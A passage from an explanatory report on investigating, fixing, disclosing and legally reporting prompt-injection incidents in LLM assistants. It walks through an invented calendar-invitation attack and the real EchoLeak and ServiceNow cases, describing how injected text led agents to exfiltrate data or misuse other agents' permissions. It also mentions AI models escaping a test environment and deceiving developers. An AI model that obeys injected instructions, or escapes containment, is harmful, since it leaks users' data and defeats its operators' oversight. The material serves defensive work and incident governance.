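| Did the user ask for this? | Messages: one question about meetings | No |
| Did someone else use the account? | Identity: the assistant's credentials, in a session from the user's usual device | Nothing suggests it |
| Where did the instruction come from? | Provenance: the description of the third event, received on Monday at 16:42 | The supplier's account |
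| Did it take effect? | Tool calls: a search, then a message that the mail server accepted | Yes |
| Why was there no confirmation? | Autonomy: the design exempts addresses the user has written to before | The rule worked as designed |
| Why was there no alarm? | Detector: a score of 0.04, with the whole text processed | The detector misjudged the text |
| Will it happen again in a later session? | Writes: nothing saved to memory | Not from memory, but the invitation is still in the calendar |

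A replay tests whether the note caused the action. The model forwards the messages in 14 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 runs without it. By the rule of three, the true rate without the note could still be as high as 15%, far below the 70% observed with it.

In Ezell's terms, the case has a cause in each group. The system cause is a rule that treats every past correspondent as safe. The contextual causes are the planted note and the presence of a sending tool in a task that needed only the calendar. The recorded reasoning refers to the note as something the user wants, which suggests an error of understanding. If the model had recognised the note as the supplier's and followed it anyway, it would have been a decision-making error. The same repair covers both errors, so the distinction matters less to the assistant's team than to the company that trains the model.

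To fix the flaw, the team adds a step before the assistant reads any mail. A model that sees only the user's request decides whether the task involves sending something. If it doesn't, the application withholds the sending tool. Nothing in an invitation can influence that decision, because the model makes it before the invitation enters any prompt. If a request is ambiguous, such as "Deal with whatever came in this morning," the tool stays available, but the user has to confirm each message.

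A complaint about a missing meeting would need a different investigation. The engineer would compare the recorded calendar output with the assistant's answer. If the calendar returned three events and the answer contained two, the detector may have removed one, an injection may have caused the model to leave it out, or the model may have omitted it without any injection. The detector's log shows whether it removed the event, and a replay without the suspicious text helps to distinguish between the other two explanations.

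### Searching old logs

The quickest search looks for the invitation's exact wording, and a second ignores differences in spacing, spelling and names. Neither would find the same attack if it were reworded. The team could also rescan old traffic with an improved detector, but 30 days of logs contain 3 million tool outputs, so a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

Searching for the effect is more practical. The model that now judges whether a request involves sending can also judge old requests. If the assistant sends mail in 4,000 tasks a day, and the request appears to involve no sending in 0.5% of them, a person would have 20 tasks to read per day, or 600 over 30 days. This search doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so it can find attacks that no detector would recognise, though not attacks that only changed an answer.

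### What a confirmed case does for the detector

The case first serves as a regression test, which checks that an old failure hasn't returned. The test should replay the whole session in a copy of the mailbox, with the detector on and again with it off. Turning the detector off shows whether the repair still works when the detector misses the attack. If ordinary code withholds the tool, one run is enough to confirm it, but any step that depends on a model needs several runs.

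The team should keep these tests apart from the set it uses to measure the TPR. Suppose the detector catches 160 of the 200 attacks in that set, or 80%. Adding 20 attacks that it is known to have missed would lower the result to 73%, although the detector hasn't changed.

The team can also use material from an incident to improve the detector. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends including this material in later rounds of adversarial training. How much this helps depends on how closely the next attack resembles the last one and on the form in which the team stores the example.

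Liu's study provides the clearest evidence about how an injection's form affects detection. PIGuard was trained on most of InjecAgent's instructions as short prompts, but when they appeared inside tool outputs, it caught them no more often than unseen ones (52.1% against 55.8%). Only nine instructions were unseen, so the gap doesn't show that training made PIGuard worse. A modest benefit is also possible, but there is no sign of a large one.

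PIGuard did much better on BIPIA, where its training examples had the same form as the test. It caught 95.1% of the injections with new attack strings, and the figure rose only to 97.9% when Liu included the half of BIPIA's strings that overlapped with the training data. Training on examples in their full setting evidently helped PIGuard detect attack strings it hadn't seen, although those strings came from the same benchmark.

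Learning from incidents works best against repeats and close variants, such as one invitation sent to thousands of mailboxes. Gakh and Bahsi's additions to Rebuff's store helped against attacks with the same disguise, and Shire and Kim's extra examples reduced false alarms mainly on similar texts. DataSentinel's training against optimised attacks didn't protect it from the attackers in Nasr's study.

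The team can add the supplier's note to a store of known attacks within minutes. For the next training round, it should save the whole calendar record, with its field names and the other events. It can then put the note into 50 harmless calendar records from different users, after replacing names and other personal details, and include a copy of each without the note. It should keep all of these records out of the test set. After training, the team has to set both thresholds again, because a retrained classifier may give every text a different score.

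Lowering the current thresholds instead would be a poor response. The lower threshold would have to fall below 0.04 to catch this invitation, and the team would first have to measure how many harmless texts score above that level.

### False reports

If users' reports can change the detector, an attacker can try to corrupt it by sending false ones. Ezell and colleagues list poisoned feedback as a possible system cause of an incident. The best-known precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. According to OWASP's guide, users flooded it with offensive messages, it began to produce similar ones within hours, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Tay learned directly from its users, but if a detector changes only when its team retrains it, the team can check the data first.

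False reports can make a detector miss attacks or block harmless content. An attacker could open 30 accounts, send each an invitation containing a particular phrase, and press "not an attack" every time the detector removes it. A classifier trained on those reports may learn to treat the phrase as harmless, and the attacker can then use it against real victims. Someone else might report a competitor's ordinary invoices as injections so that other people's assistants stop reading them.

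The team can make it harder for false reports to corrupt the labels by treating a report as a reason to review a text, but never as its label. Two people should label the text without knowing what the reporter claimed. When someone reports a missed injection, the team should also check the log to confirm that the assistant received the text. The team should count thirty similar reports from new accounts as one, since one person may have sent them all.

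For poisoned training data in general, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends an automated check for unusual labels and shifts in the data, followed by human review. The assistant's team can also test for poisoning directly by training the classifier with and without the new reports and comparing the two versions. The two may have the same average error rate even if the attack worked, because the attacker's phrase may not occur in the test set. The team should therefore take old attacks, add phrases that recur in the new reports, and check whether the version trained on those reports still catches them.

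The coalition also says that organisations should be able to trace which user inputs have entered their training data. If every training example carries the number of the report it came from, the team can remove a suspicious batch and retrain. Until it has done so, the team can go back to the previous version of the classifier if it has kept that version's file and thresholds.

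## Reporting the flaw to vendors and model providers

After an incident, the assistant's team also has to send reports, because other organisations control some of the systems involved. For the supplier's invitation, those systems included a hijacked mail account, a calendar service, an open classifier and a commercial model.

### Who can fix what

Each party can change something different and needs different information to do so.

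| Party | What it can change | What a report to it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the application | Permissions, confirmation rules, detector and thresholds | The user, the time, the session and what went wrong |
| Maker of the agent product | Default settings, and how the product handles tool outputs and links | Version and settings, steps to reproduce the attack in a fresh account, and what the attacker gained |
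| Model provider | The model's training and the provider's own filters | Model, version and access route, the full context with personal details replaced, and the number of successes and runs |
| Author of the tool | Which fields outsiders can write, and how the output marks them | The raw output and the field that held the attack |
| Host of the poisoned content | The text itself and the account that posted it | Where the text is, when it appeared and what it does |

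The team both makes and operates the invented assistant. If a company bought the assistant for its staff, that company would be the operator and would have to ask the team to change anything it couldn't configure itself.

The operator should act first, since it can stop the harm the same day. The model provider may eventually make such notes less persuasive, but it doesn't control the rule that let the assistant write to past correspondents without asking. The host can delete only the copies it holds, and the team needs its own copy before asking the host to delete them. In this case the team should phone the supplier, because the attacker may be reading the supplier's mail.

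Reports to model providers often lack basic details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the reporter's location, which determines the applicable law. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two forms included that question.

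The team should reproduce the attack in a test mailbox, using invented bank messages, before reporting it to anyone outside. The provider needs to see how the note changes the model's behaviour, and invented messages show this just as well as a customer's real ones.

### Coordinated disclosure and CVE identifiers

Software vendors and security researchers have a settled procedure for reports of this kind, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, and both keep the details secret while the vendor works on a fix. It usually goes as follows:

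1. The finder sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the flaw and proposes a publication date.
2. The vendor confirms receipt, reproduces the flaw and decides whether to treat it as a vulnerability.
3. The vendor develops a fix. If the vendor doesn't reply, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
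4. The finder tests the fix.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory and the finder publishes the research, often on the same day.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each vulnerability a public identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many vendors are the authority for their own products. The authority first reserves a number without disclosing details of the flaw. It adds a description, the affected product, the type of weakness and usually a severity score when it publishes the record. Other bodies can then add their own assessments. The US non-profit MITRE handles disputes.

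Some prompt injection flaws in agents already have CVE identifiers. Besides EchoLeak, Pustozerova and colleagues list ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520), Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) and a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773).

### Why injections fit the procedure badly

An ordinary bug is either in a version of the software or not. With an injection, part of the weakness is the model's tendency to follow text it should only read, and that tendency varies between runs. By the formula behind the rule of three, a vendor who wants a 95% chance of seeing an attack with success rate p work at least once needs

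n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. This gives 3 attempts for an attack that works 70% of the time, 5 at 50%, 29 at 10% and 299 at 1%. The supplier's note worked in 14 of 20 replays. A vendor who tried it once would have about a 30% chance of seeing nothing and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. The report should therefore give the number of runs as well as the number of successes, along with the exact model version and settings.

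Hosted models make reporting harder. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of an online service often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the vendor changes something. If the injected note stops working, the person who found the flaw can't tell whether the vendor fixed it or replaced the model for other reasons.

A fix may also stop only the wording in the report. Suppose the provider trains its filter on the supplier's note and then sees no success in 20 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that note's success rate is now about 15%, but the runs don't test a reworded note. A finder could send the vendor ten wordings and keep five others for the retest. If the fix stops all ten but the other five still work, the flaw remains.

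A report is more useful when it describes the injected text separately from what allowed that text to do damage, such as the assistant having access to a tool for sending messages while it answers a question about meetings. No vendor can promise that a model will ignore every injected instruction, but a tester can check whether that access has been removed.

### EchoLeak from report to fix

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the procedure works when the vendor accepts the report. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account. Ravia worked at Aim Security, which is now part of Cato Networks. The attack began with an email whose instructions seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned an assistant. Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through, just as the invented team's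 classifier let through the supplier's polite note.

When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information Copilot could find into the address of an image. Copilot's filter for outside links missed the format, and the user's browser requested the image automatically. A security policy was meant to block requests to unknown sites, but the address led through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed. *EchoLeak* also describes the attack as a chain of bypasses, only some of which depended on the behaviour of a language model.

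*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reconstructs the timeline from an interview with Aim co-founder Adir Gruss. The identifier's dates come from GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record with additions from other databases.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw after about three months of studying Copilot, and tells Microsoft |
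| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the CVE number |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further security problems around the flaw |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes the CVE record, and Aim publishes its research |

Gruss considered five months a very long time for a fix. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing. Publishing after the attempted fix in April would have given attackers a method while related problems were still open.

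According to the advisory text in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw and issued the identifier only for transparency, so customers had nothing to install. The public record lists Copilot as a hosted service and gives no affected version. It also doesn't say when the flaw began or when it was fixed, so a customer searching old logs wouldn't know how far back to go.

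The record also contains two severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. They agreed on 3.9 points for how easy the flaw was to exploit. For impact, the database counted only the leaked information and arrived at 3.6. Microsoft also counted a small effect on the integrity of data, and judged that the attack crossed from one security domain into another. That raised the impact to 4.7 and brought in a multiplier of 1.08:

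Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

National Vulnerability Database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Neither calculation includes how often the injection works. The closest input is attack complexity, which can only be low or high, and both calculations use low.

Microsoft said that EchoLeak compromised no customers, and Aim knew of no victims. Outsiders can't check this because the relevant logs belong to Microsoft and its customers. A victim would probably have noticed nothing, since the injected email could tell Copilot not to cite it.

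Gruss and Ravia both argue that the fix does not solve the underlying problem, because Copilot still handles trusted and untrusted text together. Their company sold protection against such attacks, which gave them a reason to stress this, but the architecture supports their argument. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another command injection flaw in the same product under the same title (CVE-2026-42824). The description is too short to show whether the two flaws are related.

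### When the vendor calls it a feature

A vendor may also reproduce the attack and decide that nothing is broken. ServiceNow did this after Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that checks business software for risky settings, reported an attack on its Now Assist agents in 2025.

ServiceNow's customers use its platform to handle support tickets. Its Now Assist has several specialised agents, which can call on each other when one can't finish a task alone. Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and used it to open a ticket with an injection in the description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the injection and called on a second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's. This worked because the agents had the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against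 prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records to an outside address and to give an attacker administrator rights.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company then updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risks and credited Costello but left the feature on by default.

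There is a reasonable case for ServiceNow's position. Customers want agents to work together, and the attack depended on settings that customers control. They can put agents in separate teams and require a person to approve any action that changes a record or sends mail. Costello says that only human approval would fully fix the problem, and he accepts that it would defeat some of the purpose of automation. No patch could keep the agents' cooperation exactly as it is and also guarantee that they never cooperate for an attacker.

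Costello objects to the default and wants customers to turn the feature on themselves. ServiceNow automatically puts agents in the same channel into one team and lets them find each other, often without the customer realising it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits when customers worry about them, but Costello has the better argument on this point. A user obtained a ticket that the access rules barred them from reading, and few customers would call that intended. If the feature were off by default, companies that wanted it could still turn it on, and the others wouldn't depend on someone reading a documentation page.

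ServiceNow treated another AppOmni finding, BodySnatcher, differently. The flaw let an attacker who knew only a user's email address impersonate that user. ServiceNow fixed it in October 2025 and, CyberScoop reports, sent patches to partners and self-hosting customers. A correct login check could separate the account's owner from the attacker, but there is no comparable way to separate an injected request for help from a legitimate one when both reach the agent as text.

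Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. According to the rules, such features often shouldn't be disabled but need protections against exploitation at scale. A vendor with a category for abuse risks can accept and reward a report without first agreeing that the design was wrong.

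The assistant's team could easily have made the same choice as ServiceNow. The assistant's exemption for past correspondents also worked as designed, so before the incident the team might have dismissed a report about it. The team would have reached a better answer by asking whether an outsider could get something they had no right to than by asking whether the software followed its specification.

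### What bug bounties pay for

Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports that meet published conditions. OpenAI and Google both pay for reports of some prompt injections, but their conditions differ.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Which injections qualify | Third-party text that takes over a victim's agent, such as its browser or ChatGPT Agent | Indirect injections with a security impact, such as unlocking a smart lock through Google Home |
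| Proof | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive data, reproducible at least 50% of the time | A verifiable exploit |
| Highest payment | $7,500 | $20,000 for harmful actions, $15,000 for stolen data and $5,000 for helping phishing, with bonuses of up to $30,000 in total for one report |

The conditions for OpenAI come from its published safety bounty rules. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news summary, gives the maximum payment and adds that the report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and suggest a remedy. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The figures for Google's payments come from another news summary, by Particle News.

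Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, and *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, and it couldn't find a clear way to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. The first reason doesn't apply to an indirect injection, whose victim is someone other than the attacker, but the second does, since a hundred reworded invitations could all exploit one rule about past correspondents. A vendor can avoid paying for each version by counting the rule as the bug, regardless of the wording used to exploit it.

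OpenAI's 50% requirement makes reports quick to check, since an attack that meets it will nearly always succeed at least once in five attempts. But it excludes attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. An invitation that works 10% of the time and reaches 1,000 users would cause about 100 incidents. A finder whose attack has a success rate near 50% also needs more runs than they might expect to show that it qualifies. An attack that worked exactly half the time would succeed at least 14 times in about 6% of 20-run tests, so the 14 successes in the supplier's note don't quite show that the attack meets the requirement. The chance of such an attack succeeding at least 28 times in 40 runs would be below 1%.

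The assistant's team can't count on either programme, because both mainly cover the vendors' own products. An attack on an outside application that uses the same model may not qualify. The invitation that hides a meeting might not qualify even in a covered product, because no data leaks and it isn't clear that a missing line in an answer counts as a harmful action. A finder can still report a flaw that earns no money, and if nobody does, the vendor may learn only about the attacks it pays for.

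### One flaw in many products

Prompt injections rarely depend on a single vendor's mistake. Willison (2025) writes that he had already seen attacks like EchoLeak in a dozen products. In each, an injection made the model put private data into a web address. Pustozerova and colleagues list it as an open research question how to tell whether a flaw found in one agent affects others.

Coordinating with more vendors makes a flaw harder to keep secret. If Aim had told every maker of a similar assistant in January 2025, some could have protected their users months earlier. But more people would have known the method while Copilot was still vulnerable, and the vendors would have had to agree on a publication date. Aim instead told Microsoft and hoped that publishing later would alert the others. For conventional software, the CERT Coordination Center often manages such cases, and a protocol called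 Vultron formally describes the stages each vendor must go through. According to Longpre and colleagues, AI researchers seldom know of these coordinators, and there is little sign that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

A finder therefore has to report the same flaw repeatedly, on forms that differ widely. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has 53. In 2026, Longpre's team presented FLARE-AI, which they designed so that one form could serve many recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and MITRE.

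The form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI refers the reporter to specialist authorities and stops, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. For the supplier's invitation, both would be yes, so the reporter would see questions about the harm and the attacker. Only six fields are mandatory, and the longest version of the form has about 30.

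FLARE-AI then builds a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the answers. If the report names a particular model, the list includes its developer, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI sends the report to the recipients the reporter picks, either by email or directly to their systems. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. It can convert reports into the formats that CERT and the CVE system use, but it doesn't produce the reports that regulators require.

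There is little evidence so far that the form works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous and some "unknown" options missing, and they wanted to be able to explain each file they attached. The designers changed the form in response. The researchers' experience suggests that people can fill it in, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports, quicker fixes or better coordination, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

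Easier reporting could also produce many duplicates. Some of the researchers warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested detecting duplicates by meaning. That may not be enough for injections, because unrelated texts can exploit the same permission and nearly identical ones can exploit different tools. Grouping reports by what the attacker gained, and through which tool, would give recipients something closer to a list of what they have to fix.

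### Protection for the people who report

Testing someone else's assistant may break its terms of use, and possibly a law against unauthorised access. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential for AI research too, and acknowledge that a better reporting form does not settle a researcher's liability.

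A safe harbour covers only what the vendor has the power to permit. The model provider's permission to run injection tests doesn't authorise anyone to attack the assistant, and the assistant's team can't give permission on behalf of the calendar service or another user. Injection tests can easily affect people and services that haven't given permission, because an agent that follows the attack may send real mail to a real person. Costello avoided this problem in his demonstration by setting up both the attacker's account and the agents himself.

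Laws now require some organisations to have a channel for reports, including US federal agencies and their IT contractors, and software manufacturers under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Longpre and colleagues). A duty to accept reports doesn't by itself protect the person who sends them. Anonymity can help, but only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow it: Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity also makes it harder for a vendor to follow up, and a vendor that can't reproduce an injection usually needs to ask the finder about the model version or settings.

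The assistant's team will also receive such reports, so it should publish a reporting address and its own safe harbour. The rules could allow injections against accounts the tester owns, using invented mail, and require the tester to stop once the assistant has taken one forbidden action. They should state that a report qualifies even if the assistant behaved as designed. The team could also offer free test accounts with a sample mailbox, so that nobody has to test a malicious invitation on a customer's calendar.

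## Reporting to authorities and shared databases

The team can usually choose whether to report a flaw to a vendor, but the law requires some reports to public authorities, with deadlines as short as 24 hours. Operators of ordinary LLM applications have these duties mainly under data protection and cybersecurity law. Newer laws on AI incidents mostly apply to companies that make high-risk systems or the largest models. Shared databases accept voluntary reports, which can warn other teams about an attack.

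### Four models of incident reporting

| Model | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report to a regulator, as under the EU's AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days | The authority | Questions, and sometimes orders or fines |
| Confidential sharing, as in MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation that chooses to | An attack on an AI system, or a failure of one | None | Participating organisations | Other participants' incidents, without names |
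| Public database, such as the AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Everyone | A record that anyone can search |
| Non-punitive scheme, as in EU aviation | Pilots, controllers, engineers and their employers | Listed safety events, and anything else they choose to report | 72 hours for listed events | Safety authorities | Analysis and safety measures, without names |

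Regulators can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep quiet. But according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the public has learned of recent incidents in other ways, through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had breached. GovAI also criticises how little results from mandatory reports, since the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

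Public databases depend on volunteers, so they usually lack sensitive material such as the model's written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues say would help explain why an injection succeeded. Confidential sharing may produce more detailed reports, but only participants learn from them.

Aviation comes closest to solving both problems. EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting and requires names to be removed. Its "just culture" principle protects people who report honest mistakes, but not gross negligence or deliberate violations. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that a legal duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. In the supplier's invitation case, the engineer who exempted past correspondents from confirmation probably knows the most about what went wrong and also has the most to lose by explaining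 it.

AI law offers less protection. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the European Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a fine.

### Personal data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data breaches whatever technology caused them. It defines such a breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The company that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

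A processor, which is a company that handles data on a customer's behalf, has to report to that customer without undue delay. If an employer bought the assistant for its staff, the employer would normally be the controller, and the assistant's team would report to it.

These rules depend on what happened to the data, so the team doesn't have to prove an injection before the notification deadline starts to run. The log entry showing that the bank's messages went to the wrong person is enough, and the team can add the cause later. A near miss needs no notification because no data left the mailbox. The answer that leaves out a meeting probably isn't a breach either, since the event is still in the calendar. If an injection made the assistant delete the event, that would be a loss of data.

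The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says they are still under negotiation. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that an agreement is likely in the first half of 2027. The 72-hour limit therefore still applies.

Every US state has its own breach law. Most cover only the kinds of data they list, such as a name with an account number and its access code. A stolen message about a mortgage appointment might therefore count as a breach under the GDPR but not in the US. New York and California give companies 30 days to tell affected residents.

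### Cybersecurity duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports from manufacturers since 11 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, they must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

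The Act covers products such as installable software. A phone app for the assistant would count, but a service that people use only through a browser generally wouldn't. A vulnerability becomes reportable when someone exploits it, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in design, so the team's exemption for past correspondents could count even if it worked as designed.

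A separate EU law, NIS2, covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing. They must report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The deadlines are 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification and one month for a final report. The theft of a few messages from two mailboxes may not be significant enough to report.

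Customers can also have to report incidents. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to report major computing incidents. If a bank's staff used the assistant, the bank might need the team's logs to meet its own reporting deadline, so the contract should specify how quickly the team has to supply them.

### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*). The provider must report as soon as it has found a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists shorter limits of 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious,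 irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an organisation using the system can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself, according to the guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA.

The assistant's company counts as a provider even though it uses another company's model, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. But the assistant isn't high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists high-risk fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, along with AI built into regulated products, and reading someone's calendar isn't on the list. A new version that ranked job applicants by their emails would probably be high-risk.

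In 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in the listed fields were postponed to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 itself began to apply on 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much force it has in the meantime, because it binds only providers of systems whose other rules have been postponed.

The same amendments changed where some reports go. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The national authority would normally still supervise a high-risk assistant built on another provider's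 model.

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect it. The assistant's team is not subject to Article 55, but the assistant's model provider may be, and a good report from the team could alert the provider to an incident it must report.

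### A compromise without the required harm

Pustozerova and colleagues identify a gap in Article 73, which requires a report only if an incident leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition. These harms are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A compromised agent doesn't meet the definition by itself, so flaws such as EchoLeak fall outside Article 73 unless they cause one of these harms.

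Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk assistant to sort patients' emails by urgency, and an attacker's email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. For three weeks, the attacker could reorder the queue, but an engineer finds the instruction before the attacker does so. A security team would call this a serious compromise, but Article 73 requires no report because no patient has been harmed and no other item on the list applies.

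The gap may be narrower for stolen data. A&O Shearman gives privacy violations as an example of a fundamental-rights incident, so a provider whose high-risk assistant forwarded private messages might have to report the incident. Article 73 leaves out most near misses and most cases where an attacker has taken control of an agent but not yet used it, although reports of either could warn other providers.

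Requiring harm limits the number of reports. If every injection attempt counted, the invented assistant alone would produce 3,650 reports a year. But a rule that didn't require harm could still exclude attempts that the detector or the model stopped, while covering cases where an attacker gained control of a high-risk system's actions. Sidhu and colleagues cite proposals for compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses, and note that this would increase the work for companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read each report.

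### US state laws and frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues give the four kinds of incident the law covers:

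- death or injury after someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

Only the deception case can qualify without actual harm. A prompt injection that steals a user's email fits none of the cases, even if it happens in a frontier developer's own product.

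New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it happened or learn facts that make it reasonable to believe it did, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies in New York. The public will be able to report suspected incidents to the state too. Infobae adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and includes independent audits.

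A frontier model in New York is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically make a business a developer. Training a detector won't do so either. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, fine-tuning the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 on a billion tokens takes

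6 × 86 million × 1 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations,

about 200 million times too few.

The thresholds can also exclude major incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. GovAI reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be.

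National governments are considering broader duties. A White House working group has called incident reporting by AI companies a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios. The article mentions no means of enforcement. Australia will consider mandatory reporting after an OpenAI agent gained access to government data in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian.

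### How shared databases classify an injection

The supplier's invitation would have a different route into each of the main collections.

The **AI Incident Database** accepts public submissions and covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The theft of the bank's messages would qualify, and so might an attack that the application stopped just in time. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

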